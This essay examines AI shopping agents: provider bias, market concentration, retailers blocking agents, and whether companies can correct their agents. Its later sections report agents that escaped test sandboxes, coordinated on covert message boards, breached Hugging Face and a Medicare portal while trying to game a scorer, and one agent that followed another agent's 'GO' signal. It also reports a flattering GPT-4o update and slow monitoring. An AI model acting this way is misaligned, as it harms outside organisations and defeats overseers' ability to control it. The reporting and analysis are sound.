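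The answers may still be more persuasive than a list of search results. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 responses to product questions. When ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a preference in the first person 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. A company that had sold the top recommendation would presumably want it to appear more reliably. Because the recommendations vary, a single answer in favour of a provider's partner is also very weak evidence of favouritism.

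Agents can also serve the commercial interests of companies other than their provider. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its low setting, in a mock shop where one product was the best match for each request. The agent always bought the best match when the shop had no sponsored placements, but did so only 63.3% of the time once they were added. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts. In the ACES tests, a "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, so the slot's position probably matters more than the label. A real shop could charge sellers for such a slot, and OpenAI would get none of the money unless it had a deal with the shop.

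### Telling intent from accident

A model that favours its provider's products may be responding to who owns them or to what it has read about them. To separate these, researchers could describe two invented fitness watches to Gemini, say that Google makes one, and then repeat the test with the labels swapped. A choice that follows the label would show that ownership matters, whereas picking the same watch both times would point to the description. Brand familiarity also affects choices between real products, so for those researchers could compare Gemini's choices with those of unaffiliated models, as Catal and colleagues did. Even a choice that follows the label wouldn't prove that Google intended it, since models favoured the invented Ramp AI although nobody had trained them to.

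Changes in commercial deals offer another test. Suppose that shops on Instant Checkout made up 30% of ChatGPT's recommendations while OpenAI charged the fee, and 22% after it stopped. Over the same period, the same shops' share of Gemini's recommendations fell from 30% to 28%. Changes in the shops could then explain two of the eight points, but the other six would need an explanation specific to ChatGPT, such as the end of the fee or the loss of the shops' product data.

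The partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft could help show why OpenAI's models lean toward Microsoft's services. The two companies amended it while Catal and colleagues were doing their study. If the lean came from the deal, and the new terms gave OpenAI less reason to promote Microsoft, OpenAI's later models should show less of it. If the lean came from public code and documentation, it should fade slowly or not at all.

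Companies can dispute almost any audit done from outside. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats an investigation by the news organisation The Markup into how Amazon ranks products. Without access to Amazon's system, investigators trained a stand-in model to predict the rankings from public listings, then checked which features mattered most to its predictions. The most important was whether Amazon owned the brand. But a different stand-in can give a different explanation, so Amazon could reply that the finding describes the stand-in and not its own system. Some rules against self-preferencing don't require proof of the cause, so this objection matters less in law than it does for establishing intent.

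Internal documents would be harder to dispute. Useful ones would include the agent's hidden instructions, the reasons for choosing particular training data, and pre-release tests of which products the agent chooses. A test report might show that staff had noticed a bias toward the company's own services, had a way to remove it, and released the model anyway. The company would then have chosen to keep a bias that began by accident. Financial documents alone prove less. The Information obtained internal projections that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, which give the company a motive to sell its agents' recommendations but don't show that it has sold any.

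## Who decides which agents people can use and where they can shop?

A biased agent matters less to users who can replace it, and an agent can't buy from a shop that blocks it. Companies, and sometimes governments, make many of the decisions about which agents people can use and where those agents can shop before an agent compares any products.

### What the 84% figure measures

In July 2026, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05*, after consulting about forty interested parties. According to its press release, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold "more than 84% of the market".

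The authority took this figure from the French technology site 01net, which cited Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people use apps and websites. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives Sensor Tower's market share estimates for May 2026 as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

According to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), these shares count unique users of each assistant's app and website. They don't count purchases, so a student who asks ChatGPT about an essay counts as much as the runner who sends it to buy a watch. The French opinion also counts assistants that only converse as "agents". When the opinion was published, no agent in France could complete a purchase.

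Measured by time spent in apps instead, the three leaders in early 2026 were ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, with nearly 90% between them. The number of users is also uncertain. Google said in May that Gemini had passed 900 million monthly users, but Sensor Tower estimated 662 million, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

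HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Because squaring gives large firms extra weight, knowing that three firms have a combined share of 84% isn't enough to calculate the index. They would contribute 2,352 points if each had 28%, but 3,906 if they had 60%, 15% and 9%.

The actual market shares from Sensor Tower contribute about 3,026 points. The other assistants each have less than 5%, according to Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, so the remaining 15.6% of the market adds fewer than 78 points, for a total between 3,026 and 3,104. Three equal firms would score 3,333 and four would score 2,500, so this market is roughly as concentrated as one with three equal firms.

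The index would be the same whether the agents chose a watch because of the runners' instructions, a decision by the providers' staff or an accident of training. It falls when people move from ChatGPT to Gemini, but the people who stay with ChatGPT gain no more say over their purchases. The index also counts each brand as independent, although some use another company's model. Perplexity, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models, and Apple's Siri can draw on ChatGPT. A tendency in Claude could therefore affect purchases that the index counts under one of Anthropic's competitors.

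### Starting a rival agent and finding users for it

A company that wants to offer an agent can train its own model, rent access to another company's, or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Autorité de la concurrence concludes that the last two options make it easier to start offering agents than to train models, but that new companies find it harder to grow than to enter the market.

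The main difficulty is reaching users. Like the Open Markets Institute, the authority sees an advantage for companies that can build an agent into products people already use. These companies can also keep rivals out of those products. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded competing assistants from WhatsApp, and the European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta in June 2026. This is at least one real case of the problem Bostoen and Krämer worry about, where owners shut out rival agents, although it concerns a messaging app and not an operating system.

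Bundling doesn't guarantee success, though. OpenAI and Anthropic gained two of the three largest shares without an operating system or office suite of their own. Meta AI has less than 5% despite being built into WhatsApp and Instagram, although Sensor Tower's count may miss people who use it inside those apps. Gemini is the best evidence that bundling helps. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) attributes Gemini's growth partly to its integration with Android, but Gemini has also improved as a model, so it's hard to say how much of its growth came from already being on people's phones.

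A company that rents a model depends on its supplier and on the supplier's government. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who wasn't American. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A French company whose shopping agent relied on either model would have had to find a replacement, even if neither the company nor Anthropic wanted one.

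An open-weight model gives more protection against this, because the company can keep running its copy. But the company needs engineers who can operate the model and enough computing power to serve its users. The French opinion cites an estimate that a complex task organised by an agent would cost $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single answer in 2023. The runner might be willing to pay $1.20 for help finding a $180 watch. A start-up offering one such task free to each of a million people would need $1.2 million, and it would still have to persuade them to install its agent.

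### What people do when they want to leave

Like von Thun, the Autorité de la concurrence expects the data an agent stores about its user to make it hard to switch to another agent. Some companies offer tools for transferring data, but major technical limits remain.

The runner could type her address and wrist size into a new agent in a minute, but she would have a harder time reproducing three years of small corrections, such as returning a watch because its strap gave her a rash. Even if she could export them all, the new agent might interpret them differently, and she would find out only by letting it buy a few things.

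The reaction to OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War showed better than a survey could how readily people leave an AI service. In the United States, according to Huang, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose to about three times their average in the week of 9 March 2026. Many of those users appeared to move to Claude, whose maker had declined to work with the Pentagon. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and its US market share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

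So a large number of Americans could leave the most popular assistant within days when they had a reason. But ChatGPT regained its lead in daily downloads almost at once, and many people probably added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. People with the ChatGPT app were 2.37 times more likely to use Claude than the general population, according to EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out*. Over thirty days, 3.2% of visits that left ChatGPT's website went to Claude's, up from 2.1% over six months. Some of those visitors were switching, while others may just have wanted a second opinion.

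Someone who uses several assistants already has a way to leave any one of them. If she has Claude on her phone, for example, she can ask it about a watch that ChatGPT recommended. The French authority agrees that using several assistants limits lock-in. If Sensor Tower counts a person once for each assistant she uses, its market shares don't show how many people already have an alternative.

But the people who left in March were leaving a chatbot, and few of them would have had a payment card, purchase history and standing orders to move, because OpenAI didn't launch its Wallet until November. Their reason for leaving was also unusually public, whereas a runner whose agent quietly favours one brand would see no news story prompting her to switch. Download figures don't show what people bought after switching, and a new agent may well favour famous brands and top-rated products as the old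 one did.

### Amazon goes to court

Changing agents doesn't help a user if the shop blocks the new one too. The first big legal dispute over blocking agents concerned Comet, a web browser made by the start-up Perplexity. Comet's AI agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

Amazon says that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping but later restarted it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued in November 2025. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real complaint was that AI agents "don't have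 eyeballs" to see its adverts. Amazon could be worried about both its customers' security and its advertising income.

In March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Comet's agent from Amazon while the case continued, citing "strong evidence" that it had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban.

To win under that law, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information from them and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed. Comet shops on Amazon only when a user directs it to, so the court considered that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The court also said that the ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court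 Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

This was the first time a federal appeals court had considered whether agents may legally use online platforms for their users. The ruling favored the view that an agent is its user's tool, but it concerned only a temporary ban, and the lawsuit is still undecided. The court also didn't order Amazon to make its shop accessible to agents.

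The reasoning may fit later agents less well, because Comet's user was directing it when it shopped. Suppose the runner tells her agent to replace her watch whenever it breaks, and two years later the agent logs in to a shop while she is asleep. A court would have to decide whether her standing instruction still counts as directing the agent. If it doesn't, the agent's provider might become the party that accessed the shop.

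### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and within a week it was the most popular free app in Apple's US store. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had blocked Muse from shopping on Amazon.com by 21 September. Amazon had first asked Meta to exclude the site voluntarily. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* reports that Amazon allows no outside agents.

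People who try to use Muse on Amazon see a warning that using an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers have accepted. The warning is addressed to the customer, which fits the appeals court's reasoning. If the customer is the one entering the shop, she is presumably also the one breaking its rules, an implication Perplexity's supporters may not like. Amazon can still bring claims based on its terms of service, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

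Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and can read their account pages and order histories. Meta replies that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage without being able to see them, and that it asks for confirmation before sensitive actions.

Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the passwords, but they can watch how Amazon treats a safer agent. OpenAI and Visa have described a system in which the payment network identifies the agent and the agent never sees the card. If Amazon's concern is security, it should be willing to admit an agent that identifies itself and never holds a customer's password. If it refuses that agent, it probably has a commercial reason too.

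Amazon already claims a right to decide whether outside agents can shop on its site, which goes beyond protecting security. In Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, its spokesperson argues that outside applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". One of Amazon's own agents shops on other companies' sites, and Amazon says that this agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. This arrangement favours Amazon, because its agent can shop from any brand that hasn't opted out, while Amazon complains that Meta didn't ask permission before sending Muse to its shop.

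### Walmart's registration desk

Walmart is allowing outside agents on terms it sets. If the runner registers her agents through Agent Profiles, she gets a list of them and a way to cut one off. Amazon offers neither feature for outside agents.

Registration also helps Walmart, because a shop that can tell agents apart can demand extra approval from one of them or refuse it. Walmart therefore still controls which agents its customers can use there, although it is more open than Amazon.

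Retailers' policies on AI assistants already seem to affect where their shoppers come from. Huang reports that AI assistants send Walmart and Target, which have integrated with them, more than 1.5% of their visits. Amazon's share is lower, partly because it limits crawlers, the programs that read web pages automatically. These figures measure referrals rather than spending by agents, but they show that a shop can close itself off from AI assistants today without losing many visits.

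### Two ways to connect a shop

An agent also needs to understand what a shop sells. Most product pages are designed for people, and their photographs and layout may not make the price or delivery date clear to an agent. The Autorité de la concurrence cites a claim by the software company Mirakl that fewer than 1% of product pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably. Mirakl sells a solution to this problem, so it may be understating the share.

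Companies are developing protocols that let an agent read a shop's catalogue, fill a basket and place an order. OpenAI and Google back different ones.

| | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Universal Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Stripe | Google, with a coalition that includes Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and Stripe |
| Launch | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| How a shop takes part | It applies to join, then sends regular updates of its catalogue. | It publishes a file on its own site that lists its services and payment methods. |

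Both protocols are open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code, but that doesn't determine which shops can take part. A shop has to apply to join the programme built on OpenAI's protocol, so it could be rejected. Under Google's protocol, a shop announces itself, but each agent's provider can decide whether to look at the announcement and how to rank what it finds there.

Stripe supports both protocols, and a shop could presumably do the same. Walmart could easily afford the engineers, but a shop with three employees might pick one protocol, and agents that rely on the other wouldn't find it. The authority warns that a single company could come to govern a standard that everyone needs, or that incompatible standards could split the internet into parts that don't work together.

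Anthropic set a precedent for avoiding the first problem. It created the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside software and data, and in late 2025 it gave the protocol to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. By then more than 10,000 active servers used it. Anthropic apparently valued wide adoption more than keeping the protocol to itself. But a connection to outside software is less valuable commercially than access to shoppers, so OpenAI and Google might not make the same choice.

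### When two gates stand in a row

A user can buy from a shop through an agent only if the agent's provider connects to the shop and the shop admits the agent. Either company can therefore remove a product from the user's choices, even if the other would allow it.

Suppose forty watches would suit the runner. Ten are sold only by a shop that bars outside agents, and another twelve only by shops that haven't adopted her agent's protocol. Her agent compares the remaining eighteen, and she may never learn that there were others. If she adds a second agent that uses a different protocol and reaches eight of the missing twelve, she can choose from twenty-six. She can see the closed shop's ten watches only by visiting the shop herself or using its own agent.

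Competition between companies that control access to shops helps a user when they offer her separate ways to buy and she can use more than one. OpenAI has less power to hide a shop from her if Google's agent will show it. But when a purchase needs permission from two rivals, as it does with Meta and Amazon, their rivalry reduces what she can buy. A Muse user who wanted her agent to shop on Amazon lost that option, even though neither company had a monopoly over agents or shops.

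The side that would lose less by refusing the other has more power. TechCentral.ie notes that consumers still rarely buy through agents and that blocking them is unlikely to affect Amazon's total sales much. Meta has more to lose, because an agent that can't shop on Amazon is less useful to Amazon's customers. Amazon can therefore turn away even a company as large as Meta without losing much.

This could change as agents bring in more customers. The Autorité de la concurrence estimates that agents send French shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic, but says the share could approach 25% by 2030. If a shop that got 25% of its visits through agents blocked them all, its loss would depend on how many of those visitors came back on their own. A well-known shop might get nine in ten back and lose 2.5% of its visits, while an obscure seller of running watches might get only one in ten back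 and lose 22.5%.

An AI company could therefore have little power over Amazon but a great deal over small sellers. It could tell them how to format their catalogues and which payment systems to use, and they would probably comply. Small sellers might join a large marketplace for protection, but they would then depend on the marketplace's decisions about access instead.

In the dispute over Muse, the shop, Amazon, held the power, although the Open Markets Institute expects AI companies to become the main gatekeepers. Amazon's ban comes close to control in the full sense, because the company set a goal, achieved it and could reverse its decision tomorrow. The ban is also evidence against a loss of human control, at least over which agents may enter a large shop. But Amazon's control is limited to its own shop, and it can't change which watch Muse buys elsewhere.

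## Can AI companies correct and stop their own agents?

Amazon could shut Muse out by changing what its own website accepts. Changing how an agent behaves is harder for the AI company that made it, because much of that behaviour comes from training rather than from rules engineers wrote. AI companies gain the control that users give up only if they can change their agents' behaviour when they want to and stop it when it goes wrong.

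### OpenAI withdraws a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole process, from first release to full withdrawal, took around five days.

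The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. A shopping agent could go wrong in a similar way. If runners gave good ratings to an agent that always bought famous brands, a provider that relied on those ratings would see no reason to correct it.

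The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI can undo a change within days. But OpenAI removed the flattery by restoring an older model, which works only if a better-behaved version exists. A provider whose last three models all favoured the same watch would need another remedy.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with the instructions for its chatbot Grok in July 2025. It had told Grok to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it answered on X, and Grok produced antisemitic posts, some of which praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that the faulty update had been live for 16 hours. In May, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions when the chatbot kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Instructions are evidently a fast way to steer a model, including for someone who has access to them but no permission to change them.

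### Eight weeks of warnings

A company can correct its agents' mistakes only if it notices them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated computing environments, without some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report describes several points at which staff had some sign of trouble.

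| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board and its significance. |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the internal network during a security test. | Staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. |
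| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and gained administrator rights over it. | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data. |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI. | Staff began stopping the tests and, on 20 July, found signs that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. |

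The correction of 5 July lasted three days. By 8 July, agents were online again and had built a new message board. They compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert of 19 July was about what the agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its part in the attack.

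OpenAI took more than a week to stop everything. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. Four days later, staff found and shut down another version from the same family. A company that can overlook a running version of its own model would also struggle to guarantee that a correction had reached every shopping agent.

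Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The report's admissions are probably reliable, since OpenAI had little reason to invent them.

In another case, OpenAI may have stopped its agents without telling anyone. Agents had been posting on a German wiki, and when its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent left the others instructions for continuing. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity ended abruptly after the site received visits that outside researchers linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The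 company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Outsiders therefore don't know how many cases there have been and can't calculate how often providers succeed in stopping their agents.

### What the agents were after

The attack might look like AI systems gaining the control that OpenAI had lost. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them all apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

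Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. They had already worked out the expected answers but believed the scorer would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do. The agents did a lot of damage but did not learn how to fool the scorer, so they failed to achieve their goal. By the definition used here, neither OpenAI nor the agents controlled the outcome.

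The agents' persistence seems to have come partly from training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The training then reinforced this behaviour, although nobody at the company wanted it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents would have had much less reason to attack anyone if they could have reported a task as impossible and stopped.

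Some agents did refuse to take part. Another recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company and paused, but carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. The same weakness would matter when agents shop, because a seller's agent might claim to the runner's agent that she had already agreed to pay for a subscription. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

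Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine who ended the attack. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but many of the agents' runs had already ended at the same time, around the start of 12 July, and the researchers don't know why. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI didn't cover the company's own investigation and response. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' behaviour more closely than OpenAI's ability to stop it.

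### Fifty-four days in Australia

An AI agent can hack a system without being assigned to. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the portal held only aggregate statistics, with no individual medical histories or bank details.

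Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in at the time, so apparently nobody stopped the agent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government released, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and test runs.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the government, on 10 September. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where cybersecurity staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

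Both sides had staff responsible for protecting these systems, yet they took nearly three months to uncover and confirm what the agent had done in a few hours. The delay before OpenAI noticed is evidence against provider control, but the delay afterwards was a failure to inform people, which could happen even if the company had perfect control of its agents.

Other companies have had similar problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes a series of disclosures from OpenAI and rivals including Anthropic. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

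### Fifteen minutes to notice

OpenAI's monitoring improved over the summer. During the security tests in July, the company wasn't running the system it used elsewhere to check its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI made the improvements already knowing what the agents had done.

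A better test came on 20 September, when an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and reached an outside chatbot it had no permission to use. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This was much faster than the 54 days in the Medicare case.

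But the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically, and staff were confused when it didn't. In August, the company had introduced a rule that staff should pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert fell under the rule, the response was about two hours late. The model did little harm in that time and never identified the person. But a shopping agent with a spending cap on each purchase could place many orders in the same time.

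OpenAI then looked for other gaps. It had already cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but kept some that it needed for tasks such as logging. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack these defences. According to Business Standard, the models found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that provided limited internet access. Researchers had given the models code and hints, so a model working alone might have found fewer.

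OpenAI says it has since patched its systems and tightened the restrictions. A separate check by METR and Redwood found further faults, which the company said it had fixed in its current defences. The researchers had not yet confirmed all the repairs, according to 24.kg's *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей*. OpenAI accepts that future models may find other ways out.

### Pausing training and keeping a model back

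The same incidents led OpenAI to stop a lot of its own work. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company's *Path to Astra* reports that the run restarted two days later.

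After the September incident, OpenAI again suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved a public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

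These decisions are evidence for provider control. OpenAI's leaders decided to stop, their staff carried out the decision at considerable cost, and the agents didn't prevent it. Competition didn't prevent a pause either, though it may make it difficult to keep pausing.

However, the pauses show only that OpenAI can decide whether its agents run. To profit from what a million runners buy, a provider must also be able to make its agents follow its wishes while they operate. Seven weeks after Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had been overstepping its authority in tests, OpenAI was still withholding the model. This suggests that repairing a model can take much longer than withholding it.

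OpenAI acknowledges in its November post that, for models in the research phase, "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore depends heavily on restricting what those models can access.

The failures of 2026 are consistent with the e-book experiment, in which chatbots promoted the books they were told to promote. A provider can probably steer what its agents recommend in an ordinary shop even if it cannot guarantee that its most capable models will respect limits during a long and difficult task. Steering recommendations is enough to give a company influence over which watches people buy. The failures are more relevant to the fear that no human will be able to direct the agents as they become more capable.

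### From the test room to the shop

Most of the incidents happened in testing or training, and agents may attack less often in released products. OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same security test. If agents without these protections hypothetically attacked something in 10% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million runs. The rate among shopping agents should be lower still, because buying a watch gives an agent far less reason to attack anything than an impossible hacking task does.

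Shopping agents are harder to contain in another respect. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, but a shopping agent needs to be online to compare watches and pay for one. The company says that once models have broader access, it relies more on their alignment and on controls such as monitoring. Shops and payment networks provide some protection too. Hugging Face could cut the agents off without OpenAI's help, and the runner's bank can refuse a payment even if the provider hasn't noticed a problem.

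A habit of favouring one brand would be much harder to notice than a break-in, because it wouldn't crash a server or set off a security alarm, and each runner would receive a working watch. Staff at a rival watchmaker might be the first to notice, after their sales fell, and they would have to persuade the provider that its model was the cause.

The longer a company takes to correct its agents, the more purchases an unwanted preference affects. If a million runners' agents each buy one $180 watch a year, they buy about 2,740 a day. A preference that lasted five days, like the flattering version of GPT-4o, would affect about 13,700 purchases worth $2.5 million. One that lasted 54 days, the time OpenAI took to find the Medicare break-in, would affect about 148,000 worth $26.6 million. Restoring an older model would stop the preference from affecting new orders, but it wouldn't reopen a factory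 that a rival watchmaker had closed in the meantime.

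## Can the people who run AI companies choose otherwise?

Even if an AI company could correct its agents within an hour, someone would still have to decide what to correct. Suppose the head of shopping at one company learns that its agent favours a little-known watch brand. An AI system that has studied the problem advises her to leave the agent alone, and she approves, as she did with the last two hundred recommendations. The agent would stop if she told it to, but she probably isn't the one deciding what it does.

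Leaders of AI companies have a real choice only if they can reject their AI systems' recommendations and act differently from their competitors. If they can't, regulators, directors or shareholders might still be able to choose for them.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

The most detailed figures on how much work an AI company delegates to its AI are about research. In September 2026, Anthropic released a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its Claude models. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. The table lists the four levels that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes and illustrates them with invented examples from work on a shopping agent.

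| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Engineers write and test a new way of ranking watches. |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Claude writes the code while an engineer directs each stage. |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | An engineer asks for a ranking that reduces returns. Claude designs, builds and tests it, and the engineer checks the result. |
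| AL5 | The whole task, including finding the problem and putting the solution into use | Claude notices that customers return many watches and changes the ranking. |

Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders have no standard method for comparing its figure with a rival's. Rating errors probably can't explain the whole rise from under 1%, but the true figure could easily be some way above or below 26%.

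The index measures who does the work, not who sets the goals. Claude could lead every research task at Anthropic while people still chose what the company researched. It could also have far more influence while leading only a tenth of the tasks, if that tenth included deciding which experiments received computing power.

Many decisions fall between the two. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared its best model's choice of the next step in research sessions with the human's. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is different from choosing a goal, but a researcher who knows these figures has good reason to accept the model's suggestion. After she has accepted fifty, the project may be heading somewhere she wouldn't have taken it. People are reportedly still better at judging which problems matter and when to abandon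 an approach.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a likely future in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Each person would be responsible for the output of at least 100 workers. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

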